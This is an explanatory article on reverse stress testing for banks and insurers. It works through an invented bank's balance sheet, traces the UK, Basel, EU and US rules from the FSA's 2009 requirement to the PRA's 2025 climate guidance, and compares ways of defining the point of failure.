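# Reverse stress testing and insurers' own risk and solvency assessments

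## What a reverse stress test is

A reverse stress test starts from the failure of a financial firm, or from a loss of a set size, and looks for scenarios that would cause it. In an ordinary stress test, an analyst picks a bad scenario, such as a recession with a jump in interest rates, and works out the damage. Banks, insurers and investment firms do both, and many do reverse stress tests because supervisors began to require them after the 2008 financial crisis. *Stress testing* (2026), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, lists a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency and illiquidity as possible starting points for a bank.

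In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) put 110 banks through such a test, which it reports in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The ECB set the outcome in advance as a fall of at least 3 percentage points in each bank's CET1 ratio, which is the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Each bank then had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cause such a fall. The banks described wars, energy cut-offs, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In an ordinary supervisory test, the ECB would more likely have given every bank the same scenario and compared the losses.

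### Capital and liquidity

Most of the ideas fit on the balance sheet of one small, invented bank. All figures are in millions of pounds.

| What the bank owns | £m | Where the money came from | £m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 60 | Deposits | 92 |
| Bonds | 40 | Capital | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that capital belongs in the right-hand column of the balance sheet, with the deposits, and that the bank has already lent it out or spent it on bonds. They warn against thinking of it as cash in a vault, as people often do when they speak of a bank "holding" capital. Capital absorbs losses. If borrowers fail to repay £3m, the bank's assets fall from £100m to £97m, it still owes its depositors £92m, and the owners' share drops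 from £8m to £5m. Depositors lose nothing. If losses exceed £8m, the bank owes more than it owns and is "balance sheet insolvent".

Capital is there to cover losses beyond those a bank expects. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. If it charges each borrower a little over 5% interest, it breaks even, because the interest covers the expected defaults. In the rest of this example, "loan losses" means only the losses beyond those expected.

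The other way for a bank to fail is to run out of cash. Liquidity is the ability to pay what is due now, and a firm can lose it while its assets still exceed its debts. Depositors can usually withdraw their money on any day, whereas borrowers repay over years. If too many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell assets, probably at a poor price, and it defaults if it cannot raise the money in time. Farag and colleagues call such a bank "cash-flow insolvent". Banks protect themselves by seeking funding that is unlikely to be withdrawn quickly and by keeping assets they can sell quickly. The invented bank has no cash, so it would have to sell its bonds to repay depositors.

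Insurers can also fail in both ways, with policyholders in the place of depositors. In its glossary, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2026) defines an insurer's capital resources as, broadly, the excess of its assets over its liabilities. It defines liquidity risk as the risk that an insurer cannot turn its investments into cash in time to meet its obligations, including demands for collateral.

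Solvency and liquidity problems can cause each other. Creditors who doubt that a bank has enough capital withdraw their money, and a bank that sells assets in a hurry to repay them makes losses that reduce its capital. *Measuring the stability of the banking system* (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025) models this loop, in which a bank's own reactions to a shock can worsen its distress and push it towards insolvency and illiquidity together. Stress testers have traditionally handled the two risks separately, and the ECB found in its 2026 exercise that many banks' stress-testing frameworks did not capture the interaction well.

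### From scenario to loss

A risk factor is a quantity outside the firm's control that drives its losses. The invented bank's two risk factors are x, its loan losses as a percentage of its loans, and y, the rise in interest rates in percentage points. The bank has loans of 60, so each 1% lost costs it 0.6.

A bond pays a fixed rate of interest, so its price falls when market rates rise. FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, explains why in *Brush Up on Bonds*. Someone pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with 6% interest, and a year later comparable new bonds pay 7%. Nobody will now pay $1,000 for the old bond, so an owner who wants to sell has to offer a discount. The size of the discount depends on the bond's duration. For each percentage point that rates rise, the price falls by roughly as many per cent as the duration, so a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10%.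 (Duration differs from maturity, the date on which the issuer repays the bond, though bonds with a later maturity generally have a higher duration.) The invented bank's bonds are worth 40 and have a duration of five years, so a one-point rise in rates lowers their value by about 5%, or 2.

Adding the two pieces gives the bank's loss in £m:

loss = 0.6x + 2y

An ordinary, forward stress test now takes one line of arithmetic. If the bank loses 3% of its loans and interest rates rise by one point, the loss is 0.6 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.8, and capital falls from 8 to 4.2. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) would call this a scenario analysis because two factors change at once. It would reserve "stress test" for changing one factor at a time, but in common use the term covers both.

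The formula is crude. It assumes that a bond's price changes linearly with the interest rate, which slightly overstates the loss on an ordinary bond when rates rise by a lot. It also ignores any change in the interest the bank earns and pays.

More seriously, the fall in the bonds' price may not be a loss. FINRA points out that an investor who plans to hold a bond to maturity can largely ignore its market price. A bank's accountants may also ignore market prices for some of its assets, but Farag and colleagues note that the accounts can then overstate the bank's true capital.

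How much this matters depends on the depositors. Suppose that rates rise by two points and every borrower pays. The bonds are now worth 36, total assets are 96, and the bank owes 92, so it is solvent by 4. Then depositors ask for 40 in a single week. The bank raises 36 by selling all its bonds and must sell loans to raise the other 4, but few buyers will take loans at short notice. It may well default that week, even though its assets are worth more than its debts. The loss formula covers only the first kind of failure, so an analyst who relied on it alone would miss this one.

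### From loss to scenario

To reverse the calculation, the analyst first needs a failure point, the condition that counts as the end of the firm. Suppose the invented bank fails at a loss of 5, while it still has capital of 3. The PRA, in *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015), places failure at the point where the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business, and adds that this may happen well before the money runs out.

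The reverse question is then which values of x and y make 0.6x + 2y equal to 5. With two unknowns and only one equation, there are many solutions. Here are four of them.

| Loan losses, x (%) | Rise in rates, y (points) | Lost on loans (£m) | Lost on bonds (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8.33 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On a graph these pairs lie on a straight line, and every pair on or beyond the line breaks the bank. The bank's managers can see from the line that one extra percentage point on interest rates hurts as much as another 3.3% of the loans going bad, but they can't see which of the breaking scenarios to worry about.

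They need a rule for that. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, describe the two directions as "Scenario → Loss" and "Loss → Multivariate Scenario". Their rule is to pick, from the uncountably many market movements that fit the starting condition, the one with the highest probability density. In their method the starting condition is a shock to one asset class, which is narrower than a loss to a whole firm. Applying such a rule to the invented bank requires knowing how widely loan losses and interest rates vary and whether they tend to rise together, which a balance sheet doesn't show. With that information, the bank's problem has a definite solution. A real bank has far more than two risk factors, and its losses rarely add up linearly.

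The answer also depends on the accuracy of the loss formula. If someone at the bank entered the bonds' duration as 2 instead of 5, each point on interest rates would seem to cost 0.8, and the rise needed to break the bank, with no loan losses, would go from 2.5 points to 6.25. The managers would conclude that rates are hardly a threat. The ECB faced this problem in 2026, when some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target loss. It noted that an implausibly severe scenario could mean either that a bank carries little risk or that its models respond too weakly to the scenario.

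### Where the test fits in a firm's own assessments

In its internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), a bank assesses how much capital it needs to cover its risks. The bank updates this assessment at least once a year, and its supervisor reviews it. The PRA expects the bank to consider its reverse stress test results when it chooses the adverse scenarios for the assessment.

IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) describes an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) as the process by which an insurer judges its long-term viability, risk management and financial resources, over a longer period than the regulatory capital rules cover. In an ORSA, the insurer tests its solvency against a range of stress scenarios, and a reverse stress test can supply the scenarios that it would not survive.

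One exercise can also replace the other. The ECB let banks use its 2026 test in place of the reverse stress test they would otherwise have had to run for that year's ICAAP.

### Why start from failure

Whoever chooses the scenario in a forward test largely determines the result. With loan losses of 3% and a one-point rise in rates, the invented bank loses 3.8 and survives, but with the same loan losses and a two-point rise, it loses 5.8 and breaks. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either scenario, and an analyst could defend both as "severe but plausible", the standard that guidance usually sets. The analyst could honestly settle on the milder one, especially if they have to present the result to the board.

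Before the 2008 crisis, banks' stress testers may have drifted towards scenarios their firms could survive. The Basel Committee reported in 2009 that the banks' tests had not produced large losses relative to either their capital buffers or the losses they later suffered, and that their firm-wide tests should have used more severe scenarios. These findings fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if testers could not imagine how bad things would get. In either case, models that understated the losses would have made the problem worse.

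A reverse stress test must reach a scenario in which the firm's business model fails. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the PRA's predecessor as supervisor of UK banks and insurers, set out this requirement in *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). The business model had to fail in every scenario, even after the firm had used all the management actions (steps it would take under stress, such as cutting dividends or selling assets) then available to it. Firms could include a scenario they survived to show supervisors how they had searched, but it did not meet the requirement.

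The FSA also told firms that it would not turn the results directly into extra capital requirements, which removed one reason to understate the danger. A tester can still evade the exercise by picking a far-fetched catastrophe that the board will dismiss, but can no longer submit the invented bank's comfortable scenario. With loan losses held at 3%, the tester has to keep raising interest rates until the loss reaches 5. That takes a rise of 1.6 points, only 0.6 more than in the scenario that the bank passed.

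## How the requirement arose and what the rules demand

The FSA knew about reverse stress tests before the crisis and chose not to require them. It surveyed banks, securities firms and insurers about their stress testing in 2002 and 2003 and published the findings in May 2005 as Discussion Paper 05/02, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA publishes feedback on stress testing*. Dickon Brough, an FSA official, said in a conference talk in April 2008 that the paper had listed the reverse stress test, meant to explore a firm's "point of failure", alongside replays of past crises and tests of severe but unlikely events. Hector Sants, then the FSA's managing director for wholesale markets, said at the paper's launch that the FSA planned no new rules and would instead help firms improve their practice, in a statement reproduced in Finextra's *FSA opens stress testing discussions*.

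In 2006 the FSA reviewed firms' stress testing and wrote to their chief executives. It praised firms that had tested plausible scenarios in which their profitability was "seriously challenged". Such scenarios are much less severe than failure, since a firm can have a terrible year for profits and still stay in business.

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that borrowed heavily from other financial firms to fund its loans. When those firms cut their lending in 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it the following February. Northern Rock met its capital requirements when the run began, so a stress test of capital alone would probably have missed the danger.

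### What the FSA found wrong with firms' tests

In December 2008 the FSA proposed to make reverse stress tests compulsory, in consultation paper CP08/24. Its main complaint was that firms were still not testing themselves against severe enough scenarios. As Risk.net reported in *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA found that the stresses often lasted only a short time and took little account of long market disruptions like the one then under way. Outside their trading books, firms also ignored how their risks could move together. For the invented bank of the previous section, that would mean testing loan losses and a rise in interest rates only separately. Most firms had not seriously challenged their own business models either.

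The FSA also suspected moral hazard. It thought managers felt able to handle moderate trouble themselves and expected the public authorities to step in if a severe crisis hit the whole market. If that is right, managers chose mild scenarios because they saw no reason to prepare for disasters that somebody else would pay for, not because they lacked imagination or wanted to keep the board happy. A reverse stress test doesn't remove that incentive, because a manager who is counting on a rescue can describe the firm's collapse in detail and still do nothing about it. This may be why the FSA wanted firms to describe their precautions as well as their scenarios.

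The FSA mostly wanted the new duty to give firms more time. A firm that had lost the market's confidence should be able to last until it regained that confidence, shrank and restructured, was taken over by another firm, or was wound down by the authorities in an orderly way. Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, a summary of the consultation paper, includes the FSA's warning against reading the proposal as a "zero-failure" policy. A bank could therefore gain from the exercise even if it found no way to avoid failure, as long as it found a way to fail more slowly.

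### The actuaries' objection

The Actuarial Profession, which then represented British actuaries, replied in March 2009 on behalf of its members working in insurance. In its response, *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009), it said the name "reverse stress test" was "somewhat misleading" and proposed "business model stress test". It gave no reason, but the wording of the eventual rule suggests one. The FSA required firms to carry out stress tests and scenario analyses that test the business plan "to failure". A firm can do this without reversing anything, by making an ordinary scenario worse until the firm fails. The FSA wanted the test to end in failure and the business plan to be what failed. The actuaries' name fits the second aim fairly well but doesn't convey the first.

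Their more serious objection was that the FSA had made no case for including insurers. A bank usually fails within days if its counterparties stop dealing with it. An insurer that can't write new business can go into run-off, closing to new customers and paying the claims on its existing policies until none are left. UK life insurers already had to hold enough capital to cover the cost of closing, if this was more than they needed to carry on, and general insurers had to consider that cost in their own capital assessments. The Profession added that many insurers were already in run-off and had not generally had trouble making arrangements with reinsurers and other counterparties. It asked the FSA to exempt all insurers or, failing that, either to exempt those substantially in run-off or to give guidance on what the test meant for them.

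This is a good argument against applying a bank's idea of failure to an insurer, but a weaker one against the test itself. An insurer that closes to new business may pay every claim, but its business plan has still failed, and its managers would presumably like to know in advance what could cause that. The FSA kept insurers within the rule. It exempted a few categories, such as certain friendly societies and insurers supervised from elsewhere in Europe, but not firms in run-off.

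### The 2010 rule

The FSA published its final rules in December 2009, in policy statement PS09/20, and gave firms 12 months to prepare. Hamilton (2010), in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*, explains that the FSA saw the test mainly as a way to improve planning and risk management. The regulator expected smaller firms to do simpler and perhaps mostly qualitative work.

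The published evidence on cost was thin. The FSA later told firms that several of those surveyed for its cost-benefit analysis had expected to spend nothing extra on IT. This is plausible, since they already had stress-testing systems. But "several" may be a small share of those asked, and most of them had presumably never run the exercise, so they were guessing. IT is also unlikely to be the main expense, because the test depends so much on senior people's time.

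The rule took effect on 14 December 2010 for banks, building societies and insurers, and on 28 March 2011 for investment firms. It formed chapter 20 of SYSC, the part of the FSA's handbook on senior management and controls, and a 2012 version is still online as the PRA's *Reverse stress testing*. An investment firm had to comply if it managed at least £10 billion for clients, earned at least £250 million a year in fees and commissions, or had assets or liabilities of at least £2 billion. Once the rule applied to an investment firm, it continued to apply for two more years, even if the firm shrank. A firm in a group had to run the test for itself and for the whole group.

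Under SYSC 20 a firm had to identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they were. If the risk of failure was unacceptably high, the firm had to act to prevent or reduce that risk. These duties were binding rules, but the description of failure as a loss of market confidence was only guidance.

The duty to act had a large gap, because the firm itself judged how likely each scenario was and compared that likelihood with its own appetite for risk. If its managers concluded that the danger was remote, they had met the rule and had to do nothing more. The FSA could order a firm to take specific measures when the firm's own were not enough and its failure would threaten consumers or the financial system. But supervisors could use that power well only if they disagreed with the firm about the probability of something that had never happened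 to it.

### Spread to Basel and the EU

Some UK firms complained to the FSA that no other country was requiring reverse stress tests, which made it harder to get their boards to sign. They were only partly right, because in May 2009, seven months before PS09/20, the Basel Committee had published principles under which banks should use "reverse stress tests" to determine which scenarios could challenge their viability. The Committee replaced these principles in 2018 with shorter, more general ones. Neither version binds banks directly, because the Committee has no legal powers and relies on its members to put its standards into their own rules.

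In the EU, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors included reverse stress tests in its 2010 stress-testing guidelines. Its successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), built on these in its *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018), which it still lists as applicable. EBA guidelines are not legally binding, but banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow them, and a supervisor that decides not to must tell the EBA why. The EBA publishes the replies in a table. For large euro area banks, the practical pressure comes from the ECB, which expects a reverse stress test in the ICAAP.

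### Guidance in the United States

US supervisors did not go as far. In May 2012 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (2012), also known as SR 12-7, lists reverse stress testing with scenario analysis and sensitivity analysis among the approaches that banks "should consider using". A bank could therefore fairly claim to have followed this advice if it considered a reverse test and decided against it.

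The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also made stress tests compulsory for large US banks, but those tests run forward from scenarios that the supervisors choose. The OCC (2012) said that the joint guidance did not implement the Act. In 2021 the agencies adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law.

The guidance appears to still be in effect. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC both had it on their websites with no notice of withdrawal. The Federal Reserve had added a note that its examiners have not assessed reputational risk since June 2025. This could matter for anyone applying the British idea of failure in the United States, because a loss of market confidence often involves damage to a firm's reputation. However, US examiners do assess liquidity, which includes a bank's ability to keep its funding.

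### The present rule for UK banks

The PRA took over from the FSA in 2013. Two years later the PRA (2015) used its powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to move the duty into its own rulebook, as chapter 15 of the part on internal capital adequacy assessment. That chapter, *Reverse Stress Testing* (PRA, 2015), repeats the central duty of SYSC 20 almost word for word. It came into force on 3 August 2015 and, like SYSC 20, is a binding rule.

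The PRA also has a supervisory statement, SS31/15, which describes how it expects banks to comply. A bank that departs from a supervisory statement has not broken a rule, but it should expect to explain why. The statement's fourth chapter, the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023), covers much of what used to be guidance in SYSC 20, with some changes. The FSA wrote that a firm "should" consider scenarios in which the failure of a major counterparty causes the firm itself to fail, while the PRA writes "could". The PRA also suggests that banks may use their reverse stress tests as a starting point for the scenarios in their recovery plans, which set out how they would restore their finances after a severe shock.

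| | SYSC 20 (2012 text) | Chapter 15 with SS31/15 (current) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Banks, building societies, larger investment firms, most insurers | Banks, building societies, the investment firms that the PRA supervises |
| How often | At least once a year, and sooner after substantial changes in markets or the economy | Same |
| Who signs | Senior management or the governing body | Same |
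| What follows for the firm | Measures to prevent or reduce the risk, if it exceeds the firm's own risk appetite | Same |
| What the supervisor can do | Ask for the results and order specific measures | No matching paragraph; the PRA has general powers to impose requirements on a firm |

Either text allows senior managers to approve the test without the board, although the FSA recommended in 2011 that the board sign it anyway.

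### Where insurers stand

Chapter 15 does not apply to insurers. Since January 2016 they have been subject to a regime based on the EU's Solvency II directive, Article 45 of which requires them to carry out an ORSA. EU countries have written this requirement into national law, and the UK kept it in the PRA's rulebook after leaving the EU.

Reverse stress testing appears to have a lower status than the ORSA itself, as one of the methods supervisors expect insurers to use in it. Article 45, as the EU adopted it in 2009, does not mention reverse stress tests. In the UK, the PRA sets out its expectations for the ORSA in a supervisory statement, SS19/16, and its *PS25/25* (2025) refers to "reverse stress testing or sensitivity analysis" as part of the assessment. An insurer that left out the ORSA would be breaking the law, while one that ran an ORSA without a reverse stress test would more likely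 face questions from its supervisor.

### The extension to climate risk

In 2025 the PRA tried to extend reverse stress testing to climate change for both banks and insurers, and met some of the same resistance the FSA had met in 2009. Thirteen of the 59 responses to its consultation discussed the idea. Some respondents valued the test as a check on whether a firm had assessed its climate risks rigorously, while others thought it complex, expensive and of little use. The bank trade body UK Finance (2025) wanted the work to be proportionate to the risks a firm had found in an initial, mostly qualitative assessment.

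One objection was that a scenario in which climate change alone destroys a firm would be too far-fetched to teach much. Those who raised it proposed adding climate factors to the reverse stress tests that firms already ran on the wider economy. This seems right for most banks. A flood that reduces the value of a bank's mortgages is a more credible threat during a recession than by itself, and chapter 15 does not require a failure to have a single cause.

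This time the PRA relented, and its final policy of 3 December 2025 lets firms choose scenario-based sensitivity analysis, reverse stress testing or both, depending on their business and exposure. The PRA thinks the reverse test may best suit firms with large climate exposures, and accepts that it won't be useful or proportionate for every firm. It also accepts narrative scenarios, with figures based largely on judgement, for remote and long-term risks. Elsewhere in the same document, however, the PRA expects all firms to use sensitivity analysis, so in effect only the reverse test is optional.

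The two methods are not close substitutes. In a sensitivity analysis, a firm varies its assumptions about factors such as carbon taxes or flood damage and sees how much the results change. It doesn't have to test assumptions severe enough to make it fail, so it can stay within a comfortable range. This probably does no harm if the firm has little exposure to climate risk, but it could matter a good deal for an insurer with a large book of coastal property. That insurer has the same choice of method, although it would have to show that its choice was appropriate.

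The policy is a supervisory statement, the PRA's *SS5/25* (2025), so it sets expectations, not rules. It took effect on the day of publication, but the PRA gave firms six months to review where they fell short and promised not to ask for evidence until that period ended in June 2026. Banks also remain subject to chapter 15, and the PRA expects their reverse stress tests to take account of every source of risk identified in their capital assessments. A bank that lists flooding in its capital assessment would find it hard to justify leaving it out of its reverse stress test.

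## Deciding what counts as failure

So far, the invented bank has counted as failed once it loses £5m of its £8m of capital, but that threshold was arbitrary. A real firm has to choose its failure point and defend it, and different failure points can lead to very different scenarios.

### Candidates for a bank

The law on failing banks offers one definition of failure. The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) treats a bank as failing if it has broken the conditions of its licence badly enough to lose it, owes more than it owns, can't pay its debts on time, or needs extraordinary public support. For the first three grounds, objective evidence that the event will happen soon is enough. The fourth addresses the FSA's suspicion in 2008 that managers were counting on a rescue, because managers can't use a rescue to survive the test if their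 bank counts it as a failure.

Many banks would find it easier to define failure as falling below a regulatory minimum, because they already forecast their capital ratios. In its 2026 guide to the ICAAP, the ECB suggests using a breach of the bank's total capital requirement, which combines the minimum for all banks with an extra amount for that bank. Banks also hold buffers above this requirement, and the ECB accepts that a bank may run these down in a sufficiently bad scenario.

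The comparison of capital measures assumes that the invented bank's bonds are government bonds with a risk weight of zero, that its loans have a risk weight of 100%, and that its total capital requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets. The bank then has risk-weighted assets of £60m, a capital ratio of 13.3% and a requirement of £4.8m. The last two columns show how large a single shock would have to be, with the bonds at market prices and the risk weights held fixed.

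| Failure point | Capital left (£m) | Loss (£m) | Loan losses alone (%) | Rise in rates alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the 8% requirement | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| The point assumed so far | 3 | 5 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Balance-sheet insolvency | 0 | 8 | 13.3 | 4 |

Insolvency is the least ambiguous of the three definitions and probably the least useful. A bank that defines failure as insolvency will study rate rises of four points, when it might have lost its funding at two. The £3m assumed so far also looks generous, since by then the bank would already have broken its capital requirement and its depositors might have left.

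The table has no row for inability to pay because it doesn't correspond to any level of capital. It depends on how much money depositors withdraw and how fast the bank can sell assets. An analyst who defines failure this way has to examine the bank's funding, which a capital measure leaves out, but can miss slow losses on loans. An insolvent bank can keep paying its bills for a long time if its depositors are insured or haven't noticed the losses.

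A bank can also define failure as the loss of its credit rating or its licence. A downgrade can make it harder for a bank to refinance its debts, so a bank that borrows from professional investors has good reason to study one. But the rating agency decides when to downgrade, and it may do so after the investors have left. Defining failure as the loss of a licence covers misconduct and failures of control, which can end a bank that has made no unusual losses. A bank that uses only this definition may also recognise failure late.

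### When the market loses confidence

Under the FSA's SYSC 20, a business plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry out its business as a result. SYSC 20 gives the examples of all or many counterparties refusing to deal with the firm or trying to end their contracts, and of shareholders refusing to put in new capital. A falling share price is therefore not a failure if customers and lenders carry on as before. The PRA's current guidance for banks has almost the same wording as SYSC 20.

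This can happen while a bank has plenty of capital. Consider a company with £1m in the invented bank, far more than deposit insurance covers. It gives up very little by leaving, because it can earn about the same interest elsewhere. If it stays, it could lose money or be unable to reach its cash for months. It can't check the bank's current position, because the latest accounts may be several months old. A fairly small doubt is therefore enough to make leaving sensible, and each large withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to leave.

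A bank can also fail more slowly. The ECB describes a bank whose capital has fallen but is still above every minimum. Investors and customers see a higher risk of default and demand higher rates, which reduces the bank's profits and may threaten its survival. If the invented bank had to pay one more percentage point on its £92m of deposits, it would lose £0.92m a year, about as much as if another 1.5% of its loans went bad.

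In its 2011 answers to firms, the FSA let them start from the cause of a failure, its consequence or its impact. For the invented bank, the cause might be that depositors notice how many long-dated bonds it owns. The consequence would be that they refuse to renew their deposits, and the impact would be that the bank can't make new loans and loses its income. Starting from the cause seems riskiest, because the analyst must already know the bank's weakness, which the test is meant to find. An analyst who starts from the refusal to renew still has to ask what could cause it.

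The FSA's definition also covers failures that have little to do with losses. One firm asked whether it could study a scenario in which it took too little risk and lost its customers to competitors. The FSA said yes, if the fall in income could make the business model fail. Such a firm might have an excellent capital ratio for years. The FSA wanted firms to look three to five years ahead for such slow declines, and to consider sudden failures, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud.

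The drawback is that nobody knows in advance when confidence will disappear. The PRA may ask a bank what level of financial resources it thinks would put it in a state of failure, and the bank has to use its judgement. A bank that wants a comfortable result can give a very low number. Better evidence probably comes from outside the bank, for example from the terms on which its lenders can withdraw and the capital ratios at which similar banks lost their funding.

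### The same bank with its bonds at cost

A failure point can also be flawed because of the accounts it is based on. Accounting rules generally let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity. Suppose the invented bank does this and still defines failure as a £5m fall in its reported capital. A rise in interest rates no longer reduces that capital, so the formula changes from 0.6x + 2y to 0.6x.

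Loan losses alone must now cause the failure, so they have to reach 5 ÷ 0.6, or 8.3%. If the standard deviation of yearly loan losses is 2 percentage points, that is more than four standard deviations. On a bell curve, a year that bad comes about once in 65,000 years. Real loan losses have more extreme years than a bell curve predicts, but few boards would worry about the corrected figure either, so the bank looks safe. With the bonds at market prices, a rate rise of 2.5 percentage points would have been enough to make it fail, and yields on five-year US government bonds rose by more than that in 2022.

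Losses that the bank's accounts leave out can appear there if it has to sell bonds. If 3% of the loans go bad and interest rates rise by two points, the bank loses £5.8m and fails when measured at market prices, but in its accounts it loses only £1.8m and still has £6.2m of capital. A bond that the bank carries at £1 now sells for 90p, so to pay out £9m to depositors, it must sell bonds that it carries at £10m and record a £1m loss.

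| Withdrawals (£m) | Share of deposits | Bonds sold, at cost (£m) | Loss on the sale (£m) | Reported capital (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 20% | 20 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 28.8 | 31% | 32 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 36 | 39% | 40 | 4 | 2.2 |

The bank reaches its failure point when depositors have withdrawn 31% of their money. If they all stay, it can hold the bonds to maturity and never book the loss. But large depositors may withdraw because they can see the loss, since banks usually publish the market value of such bonds in the notes to their accounts. In the United States, the loss can appear faster than in the table because a bank that sells part of a held-to-maturity portfolio generally has to revalue the rest.

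An analyst can repair the test by adding withdrawals, w, as a third variable. As long as the bonds last, the reported loss is

loss = 0.6x + w × 0.05y ÷ (1 − 0.05y)

Even this misses the earlier case in which rates rose by two points, every borrower paid and depositors asked for £40m in a week. The bank would report a loss of only £4m on its bonds, short of the failure point, but it could still run out of cash, so it needs a second failure point based on cash.

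The ECB expects banks to assess their capital by economic value and also to forecast their regulatory ratios. In its example, a bank has €100m of hidden losses on government bonds. The bank deducts the full €100m in the economic value assessment, but its ratio forecasts include only the €30m it expects to reach the accounts over two years. A run could bring much of the other €70m into the accounts within days, so a bank that tests only its regulatory ratios needs to be very sure that its depositors will stay.

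### Candidates for an insurer

The FSA also applied its definition to insurers. When life insurers asked whether "unviability" meant insolvency or run-off, the FSA told them that insolvency was one way to lose the market's confidence. An adverse audit opinion or the loss of authorisation might come before insolvency and start a decline that the insurer couldn't stop.

Insurers also have two regulatory thresholds to choose from. The higher is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which covers losses in all but the worst 1 in 200 years. An insurer that falls below it must send its supervisor a recovery plan within two months and normally has six months to get back above it. The lower is the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR), usually between 25% and 45% of the SCR. An insurer that falls below the MCR loses its licence if it doesn't get back above it within three months.

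Suppose an insurer has own funds of £150m, an SCR of £100m and an MCR of £35m. The SCR implies a 1 in 200 chance of losing more than £100m in a year. If losses follow a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation is £100m ÷ 2.58, or about £39m. That gives the rough odds below, provided neither requirement changes after the loss.

| Failure point | Own funds left (£m) | Loss (£m) | Chance in a year |
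|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the SCR | 100 | 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Breach of the MCR | 35 | 115 | 1 in 650 |
| Balance-sheet insolvency | 0 | 150 | 1 in 18,000 |

A loss of £50m is enough to make this insurer breach its SCR, so a breach is far more likely than a 1-in-200 event. Insurers therefore hold extra capital so that they still meet the requirement after a moderate shock. A breach of the SCR is a good starting point for finding out what would make the supervisor intervene, but it is a weak definition of failure, since an insurer with £100m of own funds may well recover. The MCR is much closer to failure, but an insurer's customers may have left by the time it reaches that level.

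Closure to new business doesn't depend on a particular level of own funds. Financial advisers might stop recommending the insurer after a scandal, or a competitor might undercut it for years. An insurer that treats closure as failure can find these threats, which it would miss if it tested only the two capital thresholds. But it won't learn whether policyholders get their money, because an insurer can close and still pay them, as the actuaries argued in 2009. That is a good reason to test closure and the MCR separately.

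*Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis in Life Insurance…and Beyond* (2014), by a working party of the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, suggests a milder starting point alongside failures of solvency, liquidity and customer confidence. In this scenario, the insurer survives but can no longer follow its preferred strategy. Managers may take it more seriously because they can imagine living through it. If they study nothing worse, though, the exercise becomes an ordinary stress test of a bad year.

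### A fixed loss in place of failure

Supervisors sometimes choose the outcome that banks must work back from, as the ECB did in 2026 when it set a fall of 3 percentage points in the CET1 ratio. Using the same outcome for every bank lets a supervisor compare how banks reach it, which would be hard if one bank had studied insolvency and another a downgrade. Each bank also doesn't have to settle when its depositors would leave, and it can do most of the calculations with its existing capital models.

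But reaching the target wouldn't mean failure for most banks. For the invented bank, the target is a loss of £1.8m, which loan losses of 3% would cause on their own, and the bank would still have a capital ratio of about 10%. A bank that started at 20% would be in even less danger, while one that started just above its requirement could be in serious trouble. A strong bank therefore can't use this target to find out what would make it fail. The scenarios may also differ in kind, because one bad year for loans can cause a loss of this size, whereas a collapse might need a run as well.

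The fixed target is probably the right choice for a supervisor comparing 110 banks, but it is a poor substitute for a bank's own test. The ECB allowed banks to use the common exercise in place of their own 2026 test, so a strong bank could have gone the whole year without studying what would cause it to fail.

### Signs of a bad choice

If every scenario that reaches the failure point is absurd, the failure point may be badly chosen. The bank may be that safe, but the invented bank got the same result because it carried its bonds at cost. The analyst can check by recalculating with the bonds at market value and a run on the bank. Another check is to apply the failure point to a firm that failed. Northern Rock, for example, would have passed on the morning of its run if failure were defined as a breach of its capital requirement.

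The opposite mistake is to choose a failure point that the firm could reach and still operate normally the next day, such as using up a voluntary buffer. Using up the buffer deserves the board's attention, but the scenarios that cause it may have little in common with those that would close the firm.

Another sign is that the failure point is wherever the firm's forecasting model stops working. *What is reverse stress testing*, guidance from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' body, says it is not enough to change a model's existing assumptions until the forecast breaks. If the model has no line for depositors' confidence, for example, changing its assumptions will not show depositors withdrawing their money. ICAEW adds that a business with several plausible definitions of failure may need a separate test for each. It also warns against fixing the number of tests in advance, which can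 turn them into a routine.

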